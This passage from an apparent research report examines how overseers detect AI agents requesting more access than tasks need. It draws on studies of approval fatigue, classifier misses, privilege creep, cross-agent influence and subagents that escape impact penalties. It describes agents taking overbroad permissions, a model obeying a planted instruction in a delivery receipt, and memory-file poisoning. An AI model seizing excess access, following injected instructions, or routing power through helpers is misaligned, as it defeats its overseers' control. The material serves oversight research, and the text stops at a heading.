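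The overseer should accept the item if it is reasonable spare capacity, or if the task is likely enough to need it and granting it later would be slow or costly. The overseer can also accept the whole plan if serious attempts to find a leaner one have failed, though the agent's own failed attempt should count for little.

*Substituting* the minimal variant is appropriate if it meets the requirement and nothing suggests the task will need the extra item. This should be the usual response to lasting gains, such as permanent credentials and accounts, because the agent would keep them after any need had passed.

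*A temporary grant* is appropriate if the need is plausible but uncertain and the agent could do little lasting harm before the grant expires. The system should check the approval again when the agent acts. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in 5 it stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

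The overseer should *ask for a reason that can be tested* if it can't tell whether the task needs the item. Asking for reasons alone may lead the agent to include more extras. Zhang and colleagues found that, on less precise requests, having agents justify each planned call raised the number of tools they used from 2.28 to 2.42 times the minimum. Telling them to remove unjustified calls reduced the figure to 1.74, and doing both reduced it to 1.68. But doing both also reduced the share of necessary tools that the agents called from 94% to 89%. The overseer should therefore remove the item unless the reason for it passes a test that the overseer runs independently. Zhang and Zhang likewise argue that an agent's own test results can't justify raising the limit on its authority.

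For the sales plan, the responses might be as follows.

| Item | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 extra compute-hours | Accept | Room for two more attempts |
| 34 further compute-hours | Substitute | Almost no effect on reliability |
| Exchange-rate table | Grant for one hour when needed | Only some weeks have foreign sales |
| Permanent credential | Substitute | The company's scheduler issues a new one each week |
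| Agent's own scheduled job | Substitute | The company's scheduler starts the report |
| Customer table | Ask for a testable reason | No figure in the report appears to use it |

The agent might reply that it needs customer records to find duplicate sales. The overseer could then run the report on past weeks with and without the customer table. If the totals match, including in weeks known to contain duplicates, the overseer removes the table from the plan. If they differ, the overseer could test whether customer numbers alone are enough, without names or addresses.

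## How well people and models notice the excess

An overseer has to notice extra access before deciding what to do about it, but people who review coding agents rarely reject individual requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company reported earlier. However, they reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

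That is encouraging for anyone who wants to review plans, but it doesn't mean users saw excess in 39% of them. They may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they prefer a different design. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any command, so it has excess access without having to request it.

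### A controlled test of human approval

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a second AI model, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

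| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, though those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

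Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. Low scores for people and high scores for the classifier both support that decision. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. A checker that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this study.

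Still, these objections probably can't explain a 75-point gap. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What the classifier misses

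A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a reasonable-looking request for too much access. Anthropic's March 2026 test of the classifier came closer to the harder problem. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes or no without reasoning. By itself, it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second, slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets some overeager actions through.

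With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate.

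If only one call in 1,000 is overeager, most of the classifier's blocks would be false alarms even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, because of the base-rate problem described earlier. These false alarms are tolerable here because a blocked agent usually tries another route.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A vague request can hide excess in the same way, because it seems to cover almost any extra access.

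The classifier catches some excess. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it. But the employee had stated the minimum access needed, so the mismatch was visible without a second plan. Someone who asks for a sales report every Monday doesn't specify which tables the report needs. The default rules would probably catch the sales agent's own scheduled job, since they cover recurring jobs that an agent installs for itself. The 38 extra compute-hours don't fit any group of rules that Anthropic describes.

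Other AI reviewers have erred in both directions. The judges in *SysAdmin* flagged too much. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed software requirements (written statements of what a program must do) and missed every necessity problem in every run. That task resembles reading a plan without an alternative to compare it with.

### Approving everyday actions

People do better in short sessions with plain descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach while allowing 94.1% of the required actions. Their approvals varied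 widely:

| Action beyond the request | People who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

The pattern suggests that people considered whether an action might do harm more than whether the task needed it. Reading the bank records could have helped with the trip's budget, and about a third of people accepted it. The sales agent gives the same kind of reason for wanting the whole warehouse.

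The 59.6% isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, which gave people a reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones.

Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone stops it. In a second group, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The 44 people in this group still approved 46.1% of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them. Overall, this group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

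Similar habits appear when people decide what data an assistant may use. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) had about 200 people make 20 such decisions, with unnecessary data in five of them and a warning on every one. 97.0% of participants granted unnecessary data at least once. Participants shared a workspace name in 88.9% of cases where the task didn't need it, but withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task did need them. How sensitive the data sounded seems to have mattered more than whether the task required it.

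### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Few experiments have studied people reviewing an agent's plan in advance. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some participants could add, delete, edit or split the plan's steps before it ran. This could fix faulty plans, but it didn't make participants better at judging when to trust the agent, possibly because the wrong plans still looked plausible. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its plans are weak evidence about those of current agents. The study also counted a run as correct if it included harmless redundant actions, so the results don't show whether people noticed excess.

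In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted irrelevant extra steps in an AI plan. They had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. Three plans contained a fault, and the extra steps were the fault in one of them. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

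Answering the what-if question is closer to imagining a different plan than naming assumptions is. Participants who answered it accepted faulty plans most often, and those who named assumptions did so least often, though neither group differed significantly from the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues reanalysed overall accuracy to account for differences between participants and tasks, the order reversed and the group that named assumptions came last. The what-if question also may not suit finding excess, because reviewers are unlikely to pick an unnecessary step as the most critical one.

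Better displays don't necessarily help people spot errors more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a record of an agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers one explanation. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs while overseeing agents, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. To show that access is excessive, a reviewer needs a successful run without it, which rereading the proposal can't provide. Reviewers may not think to look for this evidence, since people supervising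 an agent in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) narrowed their attention to the path it had already chosen.

### Judging one option or two

A 1999 psychology review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues distinguishes *joint evaluation*, in which people see the options together, from *separate evaluation*, in which they see one alone. Their *evaluability hypothesis* is that attributes that are hard to judge in isolation count for less in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation.

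Hsee (1996) asked people to price two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger one, but people who saw both valued the larger one more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Similarly, a reviewer has little idea whether the sales agent's 40 compute-hours is high until they see that the leaner plan uses 2.

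The closest test involving permissions comes from phone apps. In *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, Egelman, Felt and Wagner (2012) showed 483 people four similar apps side by side. The cheapest cost $0.49 and requested internet access, location and audio recording, while the most expensive cost $1.99 and requested only internet access. The cheapest was the most popular, chosen by 212 people, and 120 chose the most expensive. Random choice would have given each app about 121, so the 120 alone proves little. However, people who said they cared more about privacy tended to choose more expensive apps, and permissions were the most common reason for choosing the most expensive one.

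In a second experiment, 353 Android users saw a single app whose permissions varied at random. They said how much they would have to be paid to install and use it, and what it should cost. Only access to contacts raised the payment they wanted, and no permission had an observable effect on the suggested price. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, though the experiments differed in their questions and permissions as well as in the number of apps shown. Egelman and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and treat their results as upper bounds.

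People don't always prefer the leaner option when they see two together. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, gives an example that the blog Marginal Revolution (2018) repeats in a post with the same title. When people see each package alone, they tend to pay more for 10 valuable baseball cards than for 10 valuable cards and 3 lesser ones, but when they see both, they tend to prefer the larger package. Sunstein concludes that the experiments don't settle whether judging options separately or judging them together is reliable.

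A bundled plan could benefit in the same way. A reviewer who sees "whole warehouse" beside "sales table" might conclude that the company gets more from the first plan. It would therefore make sense to label the extras as access the agent gains, so that they don't look like features of the report.

The nearest study with AI agents concerns data analysis. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, had 48 people estimate an answer, look at AI-generated results and then revise the estimate. Each person did this once with a single analysis, chosen because its result was extreme, and once with three or nine analyses that had made different but defensible choices. Reliance on a displayed result was

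(final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

so someone who moves from 10 to 15 after seeing a result of 20 scores 0.5. Showing alternatives lowered this score for extreme results by 0.28. It also took people about 138 seconds longer and required more mental effort. Nine analyses brought only modest further improvement over three, so one or two leaner plans might be enough for an overseer.

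Only six participants suggested a specific alternative method when asked what they would try next, which is a good reason to give reviewers a written variant instead of expecting them to imagine one. But the alternatives in this study didn't differ in how much access they gave the agent, and people saw them only after the work was finished.

### AI judges that compare two answers

An AI reviewer can score each plan separately or choose between two. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that compare two answers agree better with people, because they can measure each answer against the other. But the order of the answers can affect their choice, and length and tone sway them more than they sway judges that score one answer at a time. Judges that score one at a time are easier to fool with text written to deceive them.

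In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), judges were told to assess only whether an answer followed its instructions. They still favoured assertive, wordy and flattering answers when comparing two, but their scores were much more stable when they rated each answer separately. These biases could favour a bundled plan, which is likely to be longer than its minimal variant and may include a confident justification for every extra.

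Forcing a choice can also create a preference where there is hardly any difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older OpenAI models gave pairs of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. They still picked winners when they had to choose, and the winner often changed when they judged the same pair again.

"Which plan is better?" is a poor question for an AI overseer because, if both plans do the task equally well, the answer may depend on wording or order. The overseer should get more reliable answers by asking whether each plan does the task, and then separately what the original plan takes that the stripped-down version doesn't. It can also remove the agent's justifications and run the comparison in both orders. In Overman and Bayati's tests, a small model's scores were enough to keep planted flaws near a chosen rate, so even a weak judge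 can be useful in a comparison. None of the studies of judging bias asked models about access, so these precautions still need testing on real plans.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown reviewers an agent's plan beside a minimal variant and measured whether they noticed more excess. One could be fairly simple. Reviewers would judge plans for ordinary office tasks, half of them with planted excess and half already minimal. Each reviewer would be in one of four groups:

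| Group | What the reviewer sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan alone | Current practice |
| 2 | The plan and a list of what it leaves the agent | Tests whether a list is enough |
| 3 | The plan and a minimal variant | Tests the comparison |
| 4 | The plan and a reworded copy with the same access | Tests whether any second plan makes people more careful |

For plans that are already minimal, the third group would see another equally minimal plan, so that the presence of a second plan doesn't reveal the answer. Reviewers would have to name the specific items that the task doesn't need. The researchers would also count how often reviewers reject necessary items, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

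If reviewers found the excess 60% of the time with the plan alone and 80% of the time with the stripped-down variant beside it, each group would need 82 people judging one bundled plan each. That number comes from the sample-size formula given earlier, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The 60% figure is about the rate at which Yan's first group blocked overreach. AI reviewers could judge the same plans, with the order of the two plans reversed in half of the trials. To measure fatigue, some people would see their plan first and others after 50 routine approvals.

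The experiment should record whether reviewers notice excess permissions separately from whether they approve them. Software can list the extra permissions by comparing a plan with its minimal variant, so the reviewer mainly has to decide what to do about them. Yan's second group approved nearly half of the overreach even after a model had flagged it for review, and reviewers might respond the same way to a list of excess permissions.

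## When the side benefit cannot be separated from the task

The excess is zero if the minimal variant contains the gain too, and unknown if nobody can write a minimal variant. In either case, even an attentive reviewer learns little from the check, and the agent may still end up with a lot of power.

### Tasks that require the gain

Suppose a company asks an agent to manage its employees' accounts. Any plan for this job has to include the authority to create accounts and grant permissions, so the excess is zero. But the agent still decides who can see what. Parisel (2026) calls this *gatekeeping* in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* and points out that an agent can have this authority without direct access to sensitive data.

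The zero is correct, but deciding whether to give this job to an agent at all requires the comparison with doing nothing. If the company goes ahead, it can still limit how the agent uses its authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation from *scoped* delegation, which covers only some actions or resources, and *conditional* delegation, which applies only in stated circumstances. For example, the agent could manage only the sales department's accounts, and only after a manager approves each request. It also shouldn't be able to approve its own access, a concern that Parisel's method reports separately.

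Some gains that look inseparable from the task can be split over time. An agent that runs an advertising budget of $13,000 a quarter has to spend the full amount, but the company could release $1,000 a week and check the spending before each release. A plan that gives the agent the whole sum at once therefore includes more than the task requires, so it's worth trying a split before deciding that the task needs the entire gain at once.

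### Plans the overseer cannot match

Suppose an agent's plan uses the customer table and finds 99% of duplicate sales records. The overseer's best plan without that table finds 90%. If the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the overseer's plan doesn't qualify as a minimal variant. The task may need the customer table, or a better planner might reach 99% without it. If the overseer treated the 90% plan as the minimum anyway, it would count the customer table as excess even though the task may need it.

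This will probably happen more often as agents take on longer jobs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) notes that an agent's work can be too extensive and complex for users to follow and evaluate.

One reply is to withhold access regardless of the agent's plan. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that sets permissions when it assigns a task, and argues that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that was never issued. That is true, but somebody still has to know whether the task needs the credential. If the system can't determine how the customer table helps, it will withhold the table and get the 90% result.

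A more useful reply is to use the weaker plan to measure what the access adds. Using the customer table raises accuracy by 9 points, and the overseer can decide whether that gain justifies the access without knowing whether a better plan exists. It might for sending invoices but not for a weekly summary.

### Gains that add up over time

An agent can accumulate more access than any job needs even if each of its plans requests only necessary permissions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study permissions that outlast their use, which they call *privilege creep*, in *CreepScope*. At each step of a job, they count one unit for every permission the agent could use but doesn't need at that step. Suppose the sales report takes three steps (reading the table, saving the report and emailing it), each needing its own permission.

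| When the agent holds each permission | Reading | Saving | Emailing | Total | Left over after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From start to finish | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| From first use onwards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Only during its own step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions later halves the total but doesn't change the amount left over. If each of n steps needs its own permission and none expires, the amount left over is 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2. A 7-step job leaves 21 units, and a 14-step job leaves 91.

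Yu and colleagues replayed 12 workflows of 4 to 7 steps under four policies, with these average results:

| Policy | Total | Left over after use | Permissions held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13.00 | 22.33 |
| Only what the task needs, from the start | 26.00 | 13.00 | 5.50 |
| Only what the task needs, from first use | 13.00 | 13.00 | 5.50 |
| One step at a time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

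Limiting the agent to what the task needs removed the permissions it never used, but left as much access in place after use as full access did. These numbers follow from how Yu and colleagues built the workflows and don't measure how agents behave. Jobs of 4, 5, 6 and 7 steps leave 6, 10, 15 and 21 units of leftover access, an average of 13. The zeros depend on a system that always correctly identifies what the current step needs.

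In a separate test, a small older model, Qwen2 7B, had to send one approved email. An untrusted delivery receipt then contained an instruction to send a second email to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs. The second email went out in the nine runs where the permission to send email persisted, and in none of the three where it had expired. The test covered only one workflow, but it shows how a permission can do harm when it outlasts the task that needed it.

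A minimal variant should state when each permission expires. The overseer should also score everything the agent will hold when the plan ends, including what it kept from earlier jobs. An agent that keeps access to one new table after each of 50 jobs could end up with access to most of the warehouse without ever submitting a bundled plan.

Steps within a job can also combine to do something the user did not allow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. When the agent later asks to send the report, the request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient.

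Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

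Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With either display, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

### Gains that combine across agents

Two harmless sets of abilities can be dangerous together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for pairs of agent skills that each pass a safety policy but whose combined abilities match a pattern the policy forbids. The paper separately tests whether an agent would use them that way.

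Parisel extends this idea to permissions held by different agents. In one example, an agent requests the release of a resource and writes the evidence for its request. Another agent reads that evidence and decides. Neither agent's permissions look too broad, but the first can influence whether its own request is approved.

To find such cases, Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The permissions involved must also be far enough apart in the company. The distance between two different resources is

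d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1, so with F = 1.75 the distance between them is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Two teams within finance are only 1.75/32, or about 0.05, apart.

In the example, the requesting agent's own permissions span 0.05 and the deciding agent's span 0.22, both well below the single-agent limit of 0.5. But the link from the first to the second meets the 0.22 threshold for an arrow. The method flags the pair because the arrow runs from the agent that wants the release to the one that approves it.

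An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything it can do itself, plus everything agents along its arrows can do. An overseer could compare this set under the proposed plan and under the minimal variant. The comparison would overstate many gains, because influencing an agent isn't the same as controlling it. The distance also doesn't distinguish reading a record from deleting it, and the model leaves out time and the order of actions. Parisel presents the result as a reason for review, not as proof that the agents are colluding.

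### Gains that go to a helper or successor

An agent might give the gain to another agent instead of keeping it. Stuart Armstrong raised this objection to impact measures in 2020. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot has to press a button at the end of a long corridor. Certain squares would give it the ability to teleport, but attainable utility preservation penalises it for getting closer to them, so it keeps its distance. If it builds a second robot, however, that robot can go to one of those squares, teleport to the button and press it. The penalty covers only what the original robot could do, which hasn't changed.

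In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) traces the problem to penalties that measure impact by an agent's own future options. An agent can reduce such a penalty by restricting those options, with or without a helper. How much this matters depends on the baseline. With stepwise inaction, the original robot can stand still and receive no further penalty, whatever the helper does. With the inaction baseline, the helper can gain power but still has to avoid some outcomes. Penalties for losing options are more robust than penalties for gaining them, so the problem is more serious for attainable utility preservation than for relative reachability.

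Simulating several steps ahead is a partial remedy. If the original robot stays idle in both simulated futures, the comparison includes what the helper does, but Armstrong finds that this amounts to an inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists. Penalising the agent for becoming better at its own goal closes the simplest loophole, since a useful helper would make that goal easier to reach, but the agent could still restrict its own options. One commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

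The best response is for the check to count a gain no matter which agent receives it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that a helper's permissions, scope and end date must stay within those of the agent that created it, and that the helpers' combined budgets must not exceed what that agent has left. An agent with 10 compute-hours left could not give three helpers 4 hours each. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that has similar limits and also retires all of an agent's helpers when it retires the agent. Without that last rule, helpers might keep running unseen after someone shuts down their supervisor, a risk that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

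Existing software applies some of these limits. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that a helper created in the build mode of OpenCode, a coding agent, could still edit files but could not create more helpers under the default settings.

It can be hard to say what counts as a helper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make agents and their successors accept correction, leaves open which actions create a new agent. The sales agent's scheduled job is a borderline case, because it is only a script but keeps running without the agent. The overseer can avoid settling this by listing every account, process and credential that the proposed plan leaves behind and the minimal variant doesn't, whoever or whatever controls them. But if the task itself requires a powerful helper, the minimal variant will include one too.

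### Gains that nobody listed

A gain that isn't on the overseer's list counts as zero. For example, Parisel's sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss, and Yu and colleagues count only permissions from a fixed vocabulary.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how ordinary conversations can gradually change the memory and instruction files that some personal assistants load in every session, which can steer their later behaviour. An overseer could easily leave this effect off the list. A sales agent might similarly save a note telling itself to always query the whole warehouse. The note needs no new permission and takes up almost no space, but it could affect every later plan.

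An overseer who looks only at the plan can miss even a familiar gain. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a request to relay messages left behind a scheduled job with no end date, and a monitoring task left two endless loops.

The overseer can catch many such gains by running both plans on identical copies of the system and comparing the copies' full state afterwards, including files, accounts and running processes. Running the same plan twice would show which differences, such as timestamps, to ignore. Any other difference that the task doesn't explain needs a closer look, even if it isn't on the list. This method only detects changes recorded in the copies, so it would miss influence over people.

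### Whether the agent chose the plan for the gain

We can't tell from the excess benefit alone whether the agent wanted it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention that addresses this. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different choice would have made that choice just as good for the agent. Someone who burns down their garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because they wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway. They don't intend to destroy the neighbour's car, even if they know the fire will destroy it, because they would still have their reason to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

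Suppose two sales agents both request the whole warehouse. One wants the customer data, which it values at 3. The other wants to avoid looking up the exact name of the sales table, which would cost it 2. Both value the report at 10. Their choices are then worth:

| | Whole warehouse | Sales table | Sales table, with customer data guaranteed | Sales table, with its name supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
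| Agent that wants the data | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Agent that wants to skip the lookup | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

If the first agent were guaranteed the customer data either way, the narrower choice would be just as good for it, so it intended to get the data. The second agent would still find the narrower choice worse, so getting the data was a side effect. Supplying the table's name would solve the problem only for the second agent.

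An agent may intend a gain only as a means to the task. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee and intends every necessary step, including resisting shutdown. Similarly, a sales agent that wants customer data to find duplicate sales intends to get the data. The overseer could supply a list of duplicates and see whether the agent still requests the customer table.

An agent can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another choice as good. Writing p for the chosen plan, q for an alternative and Y for that set, the condition is

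expected value of p ≤ expected value of q, with Y fixed as it would be under p

and no smaller set will do. A plan with six extras has 63 possible combinations to test, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

Nobody can read these values directly from a real agent, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The overseer guarantees the outcome, runs the agent again and checks whether its choice changes. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent behaves optimally after every such change and switches plans only when it benefits. In one demonstration, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

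The test can mislead when the guarantee also tells the agent something new. GPT-4 translated a set of instructions from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive the instructions described. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. The added sentence may also have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

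Even an irrelevant sentence can change an agent's choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that adding a neutral sentence to a model's reasoning changed its preferred move on a grid in 9.6% of cases. An overseer therefore needs to test a neutral sentence as a control. If the sales agent requests the warehouse in 80% of runs, in 72% after a neutral sentence and in 30% after a guarantee of customer data, the relevant drop is the 42 points from 72% to 30%.

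To run this test, the overseer must be able to return the agent to the same situation many times, with the same instructions, tools and memory, and change one outcome at a time. The agent must also believe the guarantee and understand its effects as the overseer does. A log of the original run isn't enough, because it shows only one choice under one set of conditions. Some cases will remain unclear even with this access. A method in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) generates variations on a recorded run to assess whether the agent acted intentionally, and one possible result is that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

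## Designing and training agents to take less

An overseer has less excess to look for if the agent can't take more than its task needs, or has learned not to. Developers can restrict the agent's tool calls, show it how much authority each tool carries, or train it to prefer narrower tools. Each method requires some idea of the minimum the task needs before the agent submits a plan, so someone has to do part of the comparison with a stripped-down plan in advance.

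### Rules on individual tool calls

Permissions granted in advance tend to be broad because they also have to cover the next task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. One common kind of access token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. A narrower token would be enough, but the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to edit code.

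*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that avoids this problem by writing new rules for each task. A rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, and can set conditions on the call's *arguments* (details such as the file, recipient or amount). For the sales report, the rules might let the agent query only the sales table and email only the sales director. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and gives the agent the reason so it can try something else.

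A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have planted. As the work goes on, the model can propose changes. Write A(P) for the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing new. If the sales agent finds foreign sales and needs exchange rates, a rule for that table would be an expansion, so it requires approval. A logic solver makes the comparison. A hidden instruction might fool the language model into proposing an extra permission, but it can't get that permission past the solver unnoticed.

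On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hidden instructions in everyday office tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. It did so even though the test setup approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a more careful user would have had few to review.

But the solver compares new rules with old ones, not with the minimum access the task needs. If the first rules already allow the whole warehouse, a query of the customer table never triggers a review. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary access such systems leave open. It took AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and tested whether five defences would allow thousands of calls, including many that the tasks didn't need. One task was to raise a rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but it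 would also have let the agent set the rent to 0.

### Where to narrow access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels at which developers can narrow an agent's access when it is too broad, shown here with examples from the sales report.

| Level | What the developer limits | Sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the agent can see | Hide the whole-warehouse tool |
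| Calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | No queries after the agent saves the report |
| Arguments | The object, recipient or amount | The sales table only |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | Weekly totals instead of single sales |
| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | The figures for a chart, but no credential |

Limiting the arguments an agent can pass to its tools makes a large difference. When Sharma and colleagues allowed exactly the tools each task required but put no conditions on the arguments, 35.5% of the unnecessary calls, weighted by potential harm, still got through. When they also fixed the arguments, the figure fell to 0.2%. These rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so nobody could write such precise ones for a new task, but the gap shows how much access remains when a developer only hides tools.

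Where the software checks a call also matters. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check inside the database is harder to avoid, but often the only information it has is who holds the credential. It could stop the sales agent from deleting a table, but it might not block a request for customer records that this week's report doesn't need.

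### What enforcement costs

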